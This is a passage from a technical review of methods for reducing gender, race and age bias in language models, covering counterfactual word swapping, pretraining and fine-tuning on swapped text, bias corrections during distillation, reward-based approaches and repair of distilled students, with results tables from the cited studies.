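The last row reverses the original imbalance. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) continued training finished models on swapped copies alone. This changed the models' associations more than augmentation did, but sometimes overcorrected and reversed the link between gender and profession.

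Lu and colleagues tested augmentation on a 2017 system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how much the system's score for linking an occupation to a pronoun changed when "he" became "she". Augmentation reduced the average difference from 3.00 to 1.03, while the system's F1 score on ordinary text rose from 67.2 to 67.4. But they built the test sentences with the same kind of swap as the training data, so one would expect the method to work best on those sentences.

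### Where swapping words fails

Swapping gendered words is difficult even in English, because "her" can correspond to "his" or "him". "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him", so Lu and colleagues used part-of-speech labels to choose between the two. Programs that follow such rules still make mistakes. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a woman who kisses "her friends cheek" became a man who kisses "him friends cheek".

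Names make it harder to swap gendered words. Swapping the title in "Queen Elizabeth" would produce "King Elizabeth", so Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues pointed out that this could strengthen a bias. If a text about Tom contains "He is a successful and powerful executive", augmentation adds an identical copy, so "he" and "executive" now appear together twice.

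They therefore swapped first names as well, using 2,500 male and 2,500 female names from American social security records. They paired names that were similar in both frequency and how strongly they indicated gender, because replacing a common name such as James with a rare one such as Sybil would mostly turn "Sybil" into a new marker of texts about men. But the pairing ignores ethnicity, age and class, which names can also suggest, so a swap meant to change only gender may change those too. Replacing names with placeholders doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out, the texts a model processes in use still contain names.

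The word list can also introduce a bias. Pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as male, although the word now applies to anyone. Some words, such as "uterus", have no sensible counterpart, and a list of male and female pairs leaves out non-binary people.

In languages with grammatical gender, changing one word can make the rest of the sentence ungrammatical. The Spanish for "the skilled engineer" is "el ingeniero experto" for a man and "la ingeniera experta" for a woman, so all three words have to change. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, wrote a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must follow, and generates their new forms. For the inference, it gives each combination of grammatical tags $m$ a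 probability

$$\Pr(m) \propto \prod_i \phi_i(m_i) \prod_{(i,j)} \psi(m_i, m_j)$$

Here $\psi$ is high when two grammatically connected words agree, and $\phi_i$ is high when word $i$ keeps its original tag. The most probable combination therefore restores agreement with as few changes as possible.

The program produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. It was less reliable when a sentence gave a person two roles. In the Spanish for "he is an engineer and a writer", it could change "engineer" to the feminine form but leave "writer" in the masculine.

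Zmigrod and colleagues then trained small language models on the resulting text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. Stereotyping fell by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Simple word swaps did not reduce stereotyping in every language. In Spanish, they led the model to assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" than to the correct "el ingeniero bueno" ("the good engineer").

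Qian and colleagues replaced hand-written rules with a trained model. Crowdworkers rewrote 98,583 passages so that one person had a different gender, race or age, and the researchers fine-tuned BART on these examples to do the same. The resulting model can change the pronouns, nouns and names that refer to a person throughout a long passage. But it does not preserve factual accuracy. For example, it turned an account of Queen Victoria's youth into one about King Victor, who never existed. Qian and colleagues consider this acceptable for fairness research but advise against using the method where facts matter, such as in training data for detecting misinformation.

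### Pretraining on counterfactual text

Webster and colleagues pretrained a large version of BERT from scratch on original and swapped sentences, then compared it with the public version. The first two rows of the table show how closely the model's associations between occupations and women followed the real share of women in each occupation. The next two give the average number of words per template that the model filled in significantly more often for one gender. The last row shows how steeply the gap in true-positive rates on De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies rose with an occupation's gender imbalance. Values closer to zero are better in every row.

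| Test | Public BERT | With swapped text |
|---|---|---|
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Judging how similar two sentences are | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Filling blanks after words like "poetess" | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Filling blanks after first names | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Recognising occupations in biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest loss was one point on the pronoun task. But bias decreased mainly on tests that used words from the swap list. The list contained no first names, and the model still filled in different words after men's and women's names. The slight rise for biographies is within the variation between runs. In ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the score for names worsened from 3.1 to 3.7.

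To test whether the effect would spread to other words, Webster and colleagues continued BERT's training with swaps only for names that begin with A to M. When they chose the replacement names without regard to gender, the score for these names fell from 3.9 to 1.2. It also fell from 2.5 to 2.0 for names from N to Z, and from 1.1 to 0.8 for words like "poetess". The model had apparently learned something about gender in general, but the score fell most for the names they had swapped.

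Qian and colleagues covered race and age as well as gender. They pretrained FairBERTa, a model with RoBERTa's design, on a rewritten version of RoBERTa's 160 gigabytes of training text. The HolisticBias score in the table is the percentage of paired descriptions of people that a model treats significantly differently, so lower is better. The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is again 50.

| | RoBERTa | FairBERTa |
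|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, race | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 66.7 | 63.2 |

The rewriting improved results for gender on both tests, but for race and age on only one test each. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is difficult because people express it in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago". The average score on six language-understanding tasks did not fall (84.7, compared with 84.3 for RoBERTa).

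### What equal word counts leave behind

Even a perfect swap would leave some information about gender in the text. Let $g$ be the gendered words in a text, $\bar g$ their partners, and $x$ all the other words. If $P(g,x)$ is the share of texts with a given combination, augmentation changes it to

$$P'(g,x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(g,x) + P(\bar g,x)\big]$$

This is the same for $g$ and $\bar g$, so no context favours "he" over "she" any more. But adding up both versions gives $P'(x) = P(x)$, so the relations among all the other words are unchanged.

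Swapping pronouns therefore has the same weakness as Steed and colleagues' attempt to balance the number of men and women in each occupation. If female surgeons' biographies mention patient care more often than male surgeons' do, swapping breaks the link between "she" and patient care but leaves the link between patient care and nursing. A classifier that associates patient care with nursing will still misclassify a larger share of female surgeons than male surgeons in real biographies.

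Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested for such indirect links in word2vec models trained on newspaper text and on Wikipedia. In the newspaper text, augmentation lowered the effect size for linking men with mathematics and women with art from 1.32 to 0.67. Substitution with paired names lowered it to −0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

They then checked whether the words most strongly associated with men or women before the correction still formed two groups. After ordinary augmentation, they largely did. Substitution with paired names reduced a measure of this grouping by 58% for newspapers and 39% for Wikipedia. But a classifier trained on 1,000 of the Wikipedia words still predicted which gender the other words had originally leaned towards with 88.9% accuracy.

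Some of the remaining associations may be harmless. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that "engineer" and "car" may both be associated with men, but they are also related for reasons other than gender. Removing every such link would make the model worse at handling text about cars.

Indirect cues may also explain why Webster and colleagues saw no improvement on the biographies, although there are other possible reasons. They fine-tuned the classifier on ordinary biographies, so it could have relearned the gap from those. They also warn that some of the dataset's occupation labels are wrong.

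### Fine-tuning and small added modules

Pretraining a model again for every bias is expensive. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, instead left BERT's own weights unchanged and added a small module to each of its 12 layers. Each module compresses the layer's output $h$ from 768 numbers to 48, applies a simple function $g$, and expands the result again:

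$$\text{output} = U\,g(D h) + r$$

where $D$ and $U$ are the trained weights and $r$ carries the layer's earlier result forward. The modules add about 885,000 parameters to BERT's 110 million. Lauscher and colleagues trained only these, on 105 million original and swapped sentences, using 193 word pairs.

On a test with 2,700 pairs of sentences about professions, the modules lowered BERT's log-probability bias score from 1.33 to 0.39. Webster and colleagues' model, a larger version of BERT pretrained from scratch on swapped text, scored 1.11 on the same test, so a considerable association remained even after that pretraining. But on WEAT, the modules overcorrected BERT's association of men with science and women with art, moving it from 0.79, which was not significant, to −0.98. Lauscher and colleagues tested only for gender bias, so their results don't show whether other biases changed.

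To test whether the correction survives fine-tuning for a task, Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, with and without the modules, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then evaluated the models on the same kind of sentence pairs that Hessenthaler and colleagues used, for which the right answer is always "neutral".

| Model | "Neutral" answers | Accuracy on the ordinary task |
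|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% | 84.8% |
| With the modules, all weights fine-tuned | 12.7% | 84.1% |
| With the modules frozen and a separate task module | 55.7% | 81.3% |

They varied the amount of fine-tuning data and found that the corrected model was still much fairer than BERT after 10,000 examples but had lost most of that advantage by 25,000. They called this "fairness forgetting". Webster and colleagues had found that their corrected models resisted relearning gender associations, but they tested this on a task with only 5,749 examples. Apparently, a correction that survives a small amount of fine-tuning can still be lost with more.

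Freezing the modules and training a separate one for the task seems to prevent the forgetting, but accuracy drops by about three points. Lauscher and colleagues did not train a task module on ordinary frozen BERT, so some of the rise in "neutral" answers could come from training fewer weights and not from the correction. The scores also varied widely between runs.

A developer can also apply the swaps to the task data. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on examples from several tasks that an automatic rewriter had altered, then measured how often the model's answer changed when the rewriter changed a person's group in a test example. The average rate of changed answers fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and accuracy dropped by about 0.4 points. On one task with little training data, the rate rose from 4.0% to 6.5%. The same rewriter produced the training and test examples, so these results may not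 apply to cues that it leaves unchanged.

### Counterfactuals written by a language model

More recent work uses large language models to write or select the counterfactuals. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary word swap and then have Llama 3 8B rewrite the sentence with more context. They argue that word swaps alone often produce text unlike anything in the model's pretraining data, and that training on this text makes the model worse at language.

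The smaller model that the researchers want to correct may not learn well from some of the rewritten sentences. To identify these sentences, the researchers generate several rephrasings of each one, group those that mean the same thing, and use the smaller model's probabilities for the groups to measure its uncertainty about the meaning. They discard the sentences with the highest uncertainty, for example the top 30%, and fine-tune the model on the rest.

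Parihar and colleagues tried this on BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and report that it reduced gender bias more than ordinary augmentation while preserving the models' language abilities. However, they tested only BERT and GPT-2 on tasks such as classifying biographies. For Llama 3.2, the newest of the five, they used only StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The larger model also becomes a kind of teacher, since the smaller one trains on text it has rewritten, and the larger model could pass on biases that the original word list does not cover.

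Developers can apply the same idea to current chatbots through the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard versions of this training, which reward a model for following instructions well, leave its social biases in place on public tests.

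The researchers used a language model to help build about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information. They then adjusted the rewards so that both prompts in a pair had the same expected reward. This made the chatbot's behaviour more consistent across groups without lowering the quality of its answers.

They also labelled each pair according to whether the demographic information should affect a correct answer, following a policy they had developed with domain experts. Lu and colleagues' original method omits this step and always gives the swapped copy the same label. That is reasonable for a biography, where changing "he" to "she" does not change the person's occupation. But a chatbot also has to answer questions on topics like cancer screening, where the right advice can depend on the person's sex. Even when the group should make no difference, equal rewards do not guarantee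 equal treatment. If the reward measures only how clear and helpful each answer is, a chatbot could earn the same reward for advising a man to become a surgeon and a woman to become a nurse.

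## Can the teacher's bias be corrected during distillation?

Swapping words to balance the training text changes only part of what a student learns from. In distillation, the student also learns much from the teacher's probabilities, which may still favour "he" for doctors even when the text is balanced. A developer can correct these probabilities before the student trains on them, without pretraining the teacher again.

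Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, did this with GPT-2. They made a second version of each training text with the gendered words swapped, so that "She works as a" became "He works as a". The teacher predicted the next word in both versions, and the researchers combined the two predictions into one target for the student. If $z$ is the logarithm of a word's probability in the original and $z'$ its logarithm in the swapped version, the four combinations they tried are

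$$\text{max: } \max(z, z') \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{z+z'}{2} \qquad \text{average of probabilities: } \log\frac{e^{z}+e^{z'}}{2} \qquad \text{swap: } z'$$

They then rescaled the results so that the probabilities of all words added up to one.

Suppose the teacher gives "engineer" a probability of 0.30 after "he" and 0.10 after "she". To keep the rescaling simple, assume that "nurse" has a probability of 0.10 after "he" and 0.30 after "she", and that every other word has the same probability after both pronouns.

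| Method | "Engineer" after "he", before rescaling | Target after "he" | Target after "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Max | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Swap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Averaging the logarithms of the two probabilities is equivalent to taking the square root of 0.30 × 0.10, which gives about 0.17, whereas averaging the probabilities themselves gives 0.20. The logarithmic average penalises any word that is unlikely after one of the pronouns.

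Swap reverses the teacher's preference, which counteracts the original preference in the text the student also learns from. If the text has the same probabilities as the teacher, 0.30 after "he" and 0.10 after "she", and the two parts of the loss have equal weight, the student's best prediction under swap is 0.20 after both pronouns. Under max it is 0.275 after "he" and 0.175 after "she", so the student still learns some of the bias.

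All four formulas adjust the probabilities of "engineer" and "his" in the same way. A teacher should give "his" a higher probability after "he" than after "she", but combining the predictions weakens that link as well as the one between gender and "engineer".

### Fairer text

Gupta and colleagues distilled the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, into a student with six. They then had each model continue 10,195 sentence openings about professions, such as "An animator is an artist who", and labelled the continuations as male, female or neutral from the words they contained. If a group of professions produced $m$ male and $f$ female texts, its score is

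$$\min\left(\frac{m}{f}, \frac{f}{m}\right)$$

A score of 1 means equal numbers of texts about each gender, and 0.5 means twice as many about one as about the other. The score does not show which gender has more texts. The table also gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Model | Average score | Score of the worst group of professions | Perplexity |
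|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.561 | 0.311 | 25.17 |
| Ordinary student | 0.492 | 0.237 | 40.88 |
| Corrected probabilities (max) | 0.565 | 0.313 | 41.11 |
| Swapped text added | 0.748 | 0.497 | 40.93 |
| Both | 0.901 | 0.713 | 41.73 |

Using both corrections nearly equalised the numbers of male and female texts and raised perplexity by about 2% over the ordinary student. (The much larger gap between teacher and students comes from the students' smaller size and from training them on only a tenth of the text collection.)

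Correcting the probabilities alone only brought the student back to its teacher's level. The other formulas did little better or worse, with swap scoring 0.587, the average of probabilities 0.576 and the mean 0.499. Gupta and colleagues point out that a student with only one of the two corrections still learns from a biased source, either the text or the teacher.

A second likely reason is that the correction changes only the predictions that follow a gendered word. A text and its swapped version are identical up to the first such word, so the teacher's preference for "she" after "The nurse said that" doesn't change. The test openings name a profession but usually no gender, so they depend heavily on that uncorrected prediction. Swapped text affects that prediction directly, because the student sees the same opening followed once by "he" and once by "she".

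The researchers also used GPT-2 as its own teacher, with a full-size student. The corrected probabilities alone worsened the score, from 0.561 for the original model to 0.489. Both corrections together raised it to 0.884, compared with 0.899 for ordinary fine-tuning on original and swapped text. Distillation's advantage here was in language quality, with slightly lower perplexity (27.61 against 28.56).

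Human judges rated text from the corrected full-size version slightly lower in quality than text from the original GPT-2, at 2.71 versus 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 6.

A preliminary test on race, using names and other words associated with four groups in the United States, found smaller improvements than for gender. Word lists are less reliable for race. In one example, the swap changed "Vazquez and Maritza" to "Banks and Maritza", replacing one Hispanic name but missing the other.

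### No fairer as a classifier

Gupta and colleagues used two tests to check whether a student that generates text about men and women equally also treats them equally in other ways. The first, a relative of SEAT, measures associations in many natural sentences and pools the effect sizes. The second, De-Arteaga and colleagues' task of recognising occupations in biographies, is scored by the average difference in true-positive rates between women and men. On both tests, values closer to zero are better.

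| Student | Career and family | Mathematics and art | Science and art | Gap in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.314 | 0.311 | −0.065 | 0.100 |
| Corrected probabilities (max) | 0.245 | 0.223 | −0.113 | 0.098 |
| Swapped text added | 0.366 | 0.274 | 0.016 | 0.104 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.352 | 0.260 | 0.102 |

The student that generated the most balanced text had the strongest associations on all three tests, and its gap on the biographies was about the same as the other models'. Removing gendered words from the biographies reduced the gap more, to 0.066 for a published distilled GPT-2.

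Lauscher and colleagues had found that fine-tuning can erase a correction. That cannot have happened here, because Gupta and colleagues froze the language models' weights and trained only a simple classifier on top. The information the classifier used must already have been in the representations. This fits the earlier evidence that the gap depends largely on the wording of the biographies, which neither correction changes.

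They had deliberately left internal representations out of the distillation loss, because they saw no easy way to correct them. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes one way for images. For an image $x$ and a counterfactual version $x'$ that shows a different group, the teacher's two representations $f_T$ are averaged into one target:

$$\frac{f_T(x) + f_T(x')}{2}$$

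Training moves the student's representations of both images towards this target. The method requires counterfactual images that change the group and little else, much as Gupta and colleagues needed good swapped sentences.

### Setting "he" and "she" equal

Gupta and colleagues corrected what the teacher predicts after a pronoun. Delobelle and Berendt instead correct its prediction of the pronoun itself. Their method, FairDistillation, works on models such as BERT that fill in blanks, and has five steps:

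1. The teacher and the student read the same sentence with a blank.
2. The teacher's probabilities for the blank go to a set of rules written by the developer.
3. Each rule names words that should be equally likely, and replaces their probabilities with the mean.
4. The distillation loss compares the student's probabilities with the corrected ones.
5. A second loss trains the student to predict the word that actually stood in the text.

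If the teacher gives "he" 0.60 and "she" 0.20, the correction changes both to 0.40. The total is still 0.80, so no other word's probability changes. The correction takes almost no time. For Dutch, each pass through the training data took about 40 hours on one graphics card, the same as for ordinary distillation.

The rule ignores context. In "My mother called to say that (blank) was ill", the teacher should give "she" a higher probability than "he", but the rule makes them equally likely. Delobelle and Berendt tried writing more complex rules in a logic programming language, but applying them often took more than half a second per training example.

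The method was tested mainly in English and Dutch. The table shows the log-probability bias score, the ranking gap (how many places "he" ranks above "she") and a reverse test, which starts from the pronoun and compares the probabilities of the words that could follow.

| Measure | Teacher | Ordinary student | FairDistillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, log-probability score | 1.16 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
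| English, reverse test | −0.48 | −0.55 | 0.25 |
| Dutch, log-probability score | 1.13 | −0.45 | 1.14 |
| Dutch, ranking gap | 7.47 | 6.66 | 3.98 |
| Dutch, reverse test | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.08 |
| French, log-probability score | 1.99 | – | −0.85 |
| French, reverse test | −1.15 | – | 0.04 |

Delobelle and Berendt describe lower scores on the reverse test as better. But their version of the test can give scores below zero, so distance from zero seems a more sensible standard. FairDistillation did best by that standard in all three languages.

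In English, most of the change in the log-probability score came from distillation itself. The further move from −0.27 to −0.16 is slight and may not be due to the rule. DistilBERT, the ordinary student, started from copied layers of BERT and trained on books and Wikipedia, while Delobelle and Berendt's student started from random weights, to avoid copying any bias, and trained on web pages. Either difference could move the score by 0.1.

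The English student was also weaker. After fine-tuning to judge whether film reviews are positive, it was 85.5% accurate, compared with 92.8% for DistilBERT, though it had fewer reviews to learn from. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 38.5 and DistilBERT scored 51.3. The different starting weights and training text may again explain part of the gap.

### Why one Dutch score did not move

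The Dutch comparison is closer because the ordinary student learned from a similarly small sample of web text. The corrected student's ranking gap was smaller than the teacher's by almost half. It ranked "she" ahead of "he" for 15 professions, compared with only one for the teacher. But its log-probability score stayed at the teacher's level.

The score leaves out a model's general preference for "he", so it can stay the same while that preference falls. Suppose the teacher makes "he" four times as likely as "she" in "(blank) is a (blank)" and 12 times as likely in "(blank) is a surgeon". Its score is $\log(12/4) \approx 1.10$. If a student makes the pronouns equally likely in the first sentence and "he" three times as likely in the second, its score is $\log(3/1)$, which is also 1.10. The student is less likely to use "he" in both sentences, but "surgeon" still triples the odds of "he" over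 "she".

Delobelle and Berendt interpret their result this way. The rule removes the overall preference for "he", but the student's own prediction loss still trains it on uncorrected text, where some professions appear with "he" more often than others. They kept this loss because they considered the context a useful signal. In Dutch, some job titles indicate gender, so part of the association is legitimate.

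The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The rule makes "he" and "she" equal in every sentence, so a student that copied the corrected teacher perfectly would score zero, and the prediction loss would have to account for the whole 1.14. But ordinary Dutch distillation also includes a prediction loss, and its student scored −0.45. Delobelle and Berendt could have tested their explanation by training a student without the prediction loss, or with swapped text, as Gupta and colleagues did.

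On other tasks, the Dutch student trained with the rule was at most one point less accurate than the ordinary student, with the largest difference in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both students scored more than six points below the teacher in recognising names of people, places and organisations (82.7 against 89.1), so that drop came from distillation itself.

### French and other limits

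Delobelle and Berendt call their French results exploratory because neither of them is a native speaker. The teacher's score of 1.99 means that a job title multiplied its odds of "he" against "she" by about 7.3. A job title multiplied the student's odds by 0.43 (a score of −0.85), which is a weaker association in the opposite direction. Delobelle and Berendt don't report results for a French student distilled without a rule. Ordinary distillation also reversed the sign in English and Dutch, so it might have done the same in French. The student's accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 82.5% to 75.6%.

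Professions are also hard to score in French because the feminine form of a job title can refer to either a woman who does the job or the wife of a man who does it. Only the first use is clearly relevant to occupational stereotypes.

The paper calls the method "cross-lingual" in the sense that the same procedure works in several languages, each with its own teacher, text and rules. Each teacher and student share a language, and the term does not imply that a correction made in one language reaches another.

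The rules also work only on words that the model stores as single units. BERT has about 30,000 units and builds rarer words from several of them. "He" and "she" are single units, but many names are not, and a name split into pieces has no single probability to average. This makes the method hardest to use for minority groups, whose names are often rare in the training text. A rule can equalise more than two words, so it could include a pronoun for non-binary people, but Delobelle and Berendt tested only "he" and "she".

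### Blending men's and women's words

Ahn and colleagues suspected that matching the teacher's probabilities was a major source of their students' bias, and changed that part of the training. Their method uses mixup, which creates a training example by blending two existing ones. Whenever one of 20 gendered words appears in the text, such as "father", they blend the student's input vector for it with the vector for its partner, "mother". They blend the teacher's outputs for the two words in the same proportion:

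$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_{\text{male}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{female}}, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_{\text{male}} + (1-\lambda)y_{\text{female}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the student's input word is a mix of 70% "father" and 30% "mother", and the student learns from a teacher's answer mixed in the same proportions, so it doesn't have to treat the two words as sharply different.

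The average SEAT score fell from 0.992 to 0.738, while the average on language-understanding tasks stayed at 76.7. As a comparison, Ahn and colleagues distilled a student from a teacher that had already gone through a separate debiasing method. That student scored 0.836. The average hides a difference between the three tests that use pronouns and similar words and the three that use first names:

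| Student | Tests with pronouns | Tests with names | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.647 | 1.337 | 0.992 |
| Debiased teacher | 0.547 | 1.124 | 0.836 |
| Mixup | 0.273 | 1.202 | 0.738 |

Mixup more than halved the bias for pronouns but changed it little for names. The debiased teacher reduced the bias for names slightly more than mixup did. The list of gendered words includes only one pair of names, Mary and John. Webster and colleagues had the same problem with swapped text.

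Most of the gain came without correcting the teacher. Blending only the student's inputs, with the teacher's outputs unchanged, lowered the score to 0.830. Blending the teacher's internal representations instead raised it slightly, to 1.008, and Ahn and colleagues could not explain why. They report one score per version and no spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

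### Does a debiased teacher pass its debiasing on?

Correcting the teacher first would be convenient, because one corrected teacher could train many students. Ahn and colleagues saw a practical obstacle in that many debiasing methods for BERT change only the vector that summarises the whole sentence, whereas distillation matches the teacher's output word by word. Their result with a debiased teacher suggests that some of the correction reaches the student, but they did not report that teacher's SEAT score, so it is unclear how much was lost in distillation.

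In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) measured such losses systematically, but for a different kind of bias called dataset shortcuts. These are cues that usually give the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. For example, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another might learn to answer "yes" whenever the two share many words. A gender stereotype can also be a shortcut, but most of the shortcuts they tested have nothing to do with social groups.

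They applied eight methods that discourage models from using shortcuts, as well as ordinary training, to text and image models of several sizes. For each method, they compared a large teacher, a smaller student distilled from it, and a model of the student's size trained with the method but without a teacher. They tested every model on ordinary examples and on difficult ones where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

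On average, the students did 5.1 points worse than their teachers on ordinary examples and 7.3 points worse on the difficult ones, where shortcuts fail. Some loss is normal for a smaller model, but the larger loss on difficult examples suggests that the students relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did. Compared with small models trained alone, students with a debiased teacher did better on ordinary examples but almost the same on difficult ones. A developer who wanted a small model that avoids shortcuts could therefore do as well by applying the debiasing method to it directly.

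A larger teacher did not reliably help either. In one case without debiasing, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the smallest student's gap between ordinary and difficult examples from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students close to their teachers in size kept more of the teachers' resistance to shortcuts.

Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies. They improved the training data, using text filtered to remove shortcuts and images with equally represented groups. They distilled in stages, starting with the largest model and moving down one size at a time. They also started the student from the teacher's weights. The table shows how many points, on average, students fell short of their teachers.

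| Method | Ordinary examples | Difficult examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Distilling in stages | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 |

(Cheng and colleagues also publish a combined figure for reliance on shortcuts, 12.7 for ordinary distillation, but it does not match the difference between the two columns.)

Better data helped most, as it had for Gupta and colleagues. Copying the teacher's weights gave a small gain, whereas FairDistillation did not copy them, to avoid transferring bias. Both choices make sense, since copying should carry over whatever the teacher has learned, including a correction for bias.

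This may not apply directly to social bias. The difficult examples have correct answers, so training can show a model that a shortcut fails, but the blank in "(blank) is a doctor" has no correct answer. Still, the experiments suggest it is risky to assume that a fair teacher will produce a fair student.

Developers can also deliberately train a biased teacher and use it as a guide to what another model should discard, as Li, Du and colleagues (2025) did in *BATED*. During fine-tuning, their method splits the model's representation of a text into two parts. One part learns to resemble the biased teacher's representation, and only the other part learns the task. The training data need no labels for people's gender or race, which developers often cannot collect. Li and colleagues tested seven pretrained models on three tasks and report better overall fairness and accuracy than earlier methods.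 Unlike Gupta and colleagues, they correct the bias while the model is learning the task, which may be why the correction reaches the classifier.

### When the teacher supplies only text or rewards

The methods of Gupta and colleagues and of Delobelle and Berendt both needed the teacher's probabilities, but students of today's strongest models mostly learn from text. These students can still show bias. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that, on harmless prompts, 10.50% of responses from students of a reasoning teacher contained stereotyping, compared with 4.91% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The rates of toxic responses were much closer, at 20.28% and 17.72%. Wu and colleagues' figures instead suggested that students of DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer stereotyped answers on BBQ. Neither comparison includes the teacher.

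When the student is trained on text the teacher wrote, a developer has to edit or label that text. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) proposes, among other remedies, masking sensitive words in the text or placing a marker before it to flag possible bias.

In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores a chatbot's answers and can pass on its own biases, much as a teacher does. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a paper from Meta, found that a public reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Standard training with rewards improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups.

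One of the remedies they describe is close to Gupta and colleagues' idea. The chatbot reads two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in the group they mention, and training adds a penalty when its next-word predictions differ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{JS}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ P(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $n$ is its length, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ is a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers object that this also penalises harmless differences, such as a different name or pronoun. The same problem arose with "his" and "her" in GPT-2.

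They therefore prefer to compare rewards, but a biased reward model makes this difficult. Suppose it adds two points to every answer about a man. If a man and a woman receive equally good advice, worth five points, the scores will be seven and five, and training will correct for a difference in quality that does not exist. The solution is to score both answers under the same prompt, after swapping the gendered words so that each answer fits. Both then receive seven points under the man's prompt and five under the woman's, and any remaining difference comes from the advice.

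### Repairing a finished student

Many developers download a student that someone else has distilled, so they can only correct it afterwards. Gupta and colleagues tested such a case by fine-tuning the published distilled GPT-2 on original and swapped text, without a teacher. Its average score for balanced writing rose from 0.508 to 0.869, not far below the 0.901 from correcting both text and probabilities during distillation, and its perplexity was about the same (41.63 against 41.73).

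Fine-tuning can damage other abilities, and the usual safeguard of mixing in some of the original training data is often impossible because the data are not public. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, use substitute text instead. Their repair starts from pairs of good and bad completions, such as a person returning borrowed money and a person keeping it. From these they compute the gradient of a loss that falls as the student comes to prefer the good completion. They then change the student's weights $\theta$ in a single step:

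$$\theta' = \theta - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta)$$

The matrix $G$, estimated from 10,000 samples of the substitute text, measures how much a change in each direction would alter the student's existing predictions. Suppose the gradient is 1 in two directions, $\lambda$ is 1, and $G$ is 9 in the first direction and 0 in the second. The step is then $0.1\beta$ in the first and $\beta$ in the second, so the repair mostly uses changes that don't affect the student's other behaviour.

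Shubham and colleagues repaired six students of GPT-2 and Qwen models, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters. The students' ethics scores improved by 5% to 9% and their truthfulness scores by 2% to 6%. Perplexity never rose by more than 1.6%, and sometimes fell.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores are logarithms of odds. The largest improvement in truthfulness, from 5.25 to 4.93, is reported as 6%, but it reduces the odds by about 27% ($e^{-0.32} \approx 0.73$). The researchers compared the probabilities of prepared answers and did not have the students write their own, so it is unclear how often a repaired student would answer differently. They also do not report the teachers' scores, which would show how much of the loss from distillation the repair recovered. They did not test social bias, and although the method could use pairs in which one completion relies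 on a stereotype, it is unknown whether the effect would spread beyond the groups in those pairs.

A developer can also leave the student's weights alone and correct its predictions as it writes. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, run the model on two versions of a prompt, the real one and one with words such as "he" or "Muslim" masked. They blend the raw scores for the next word:

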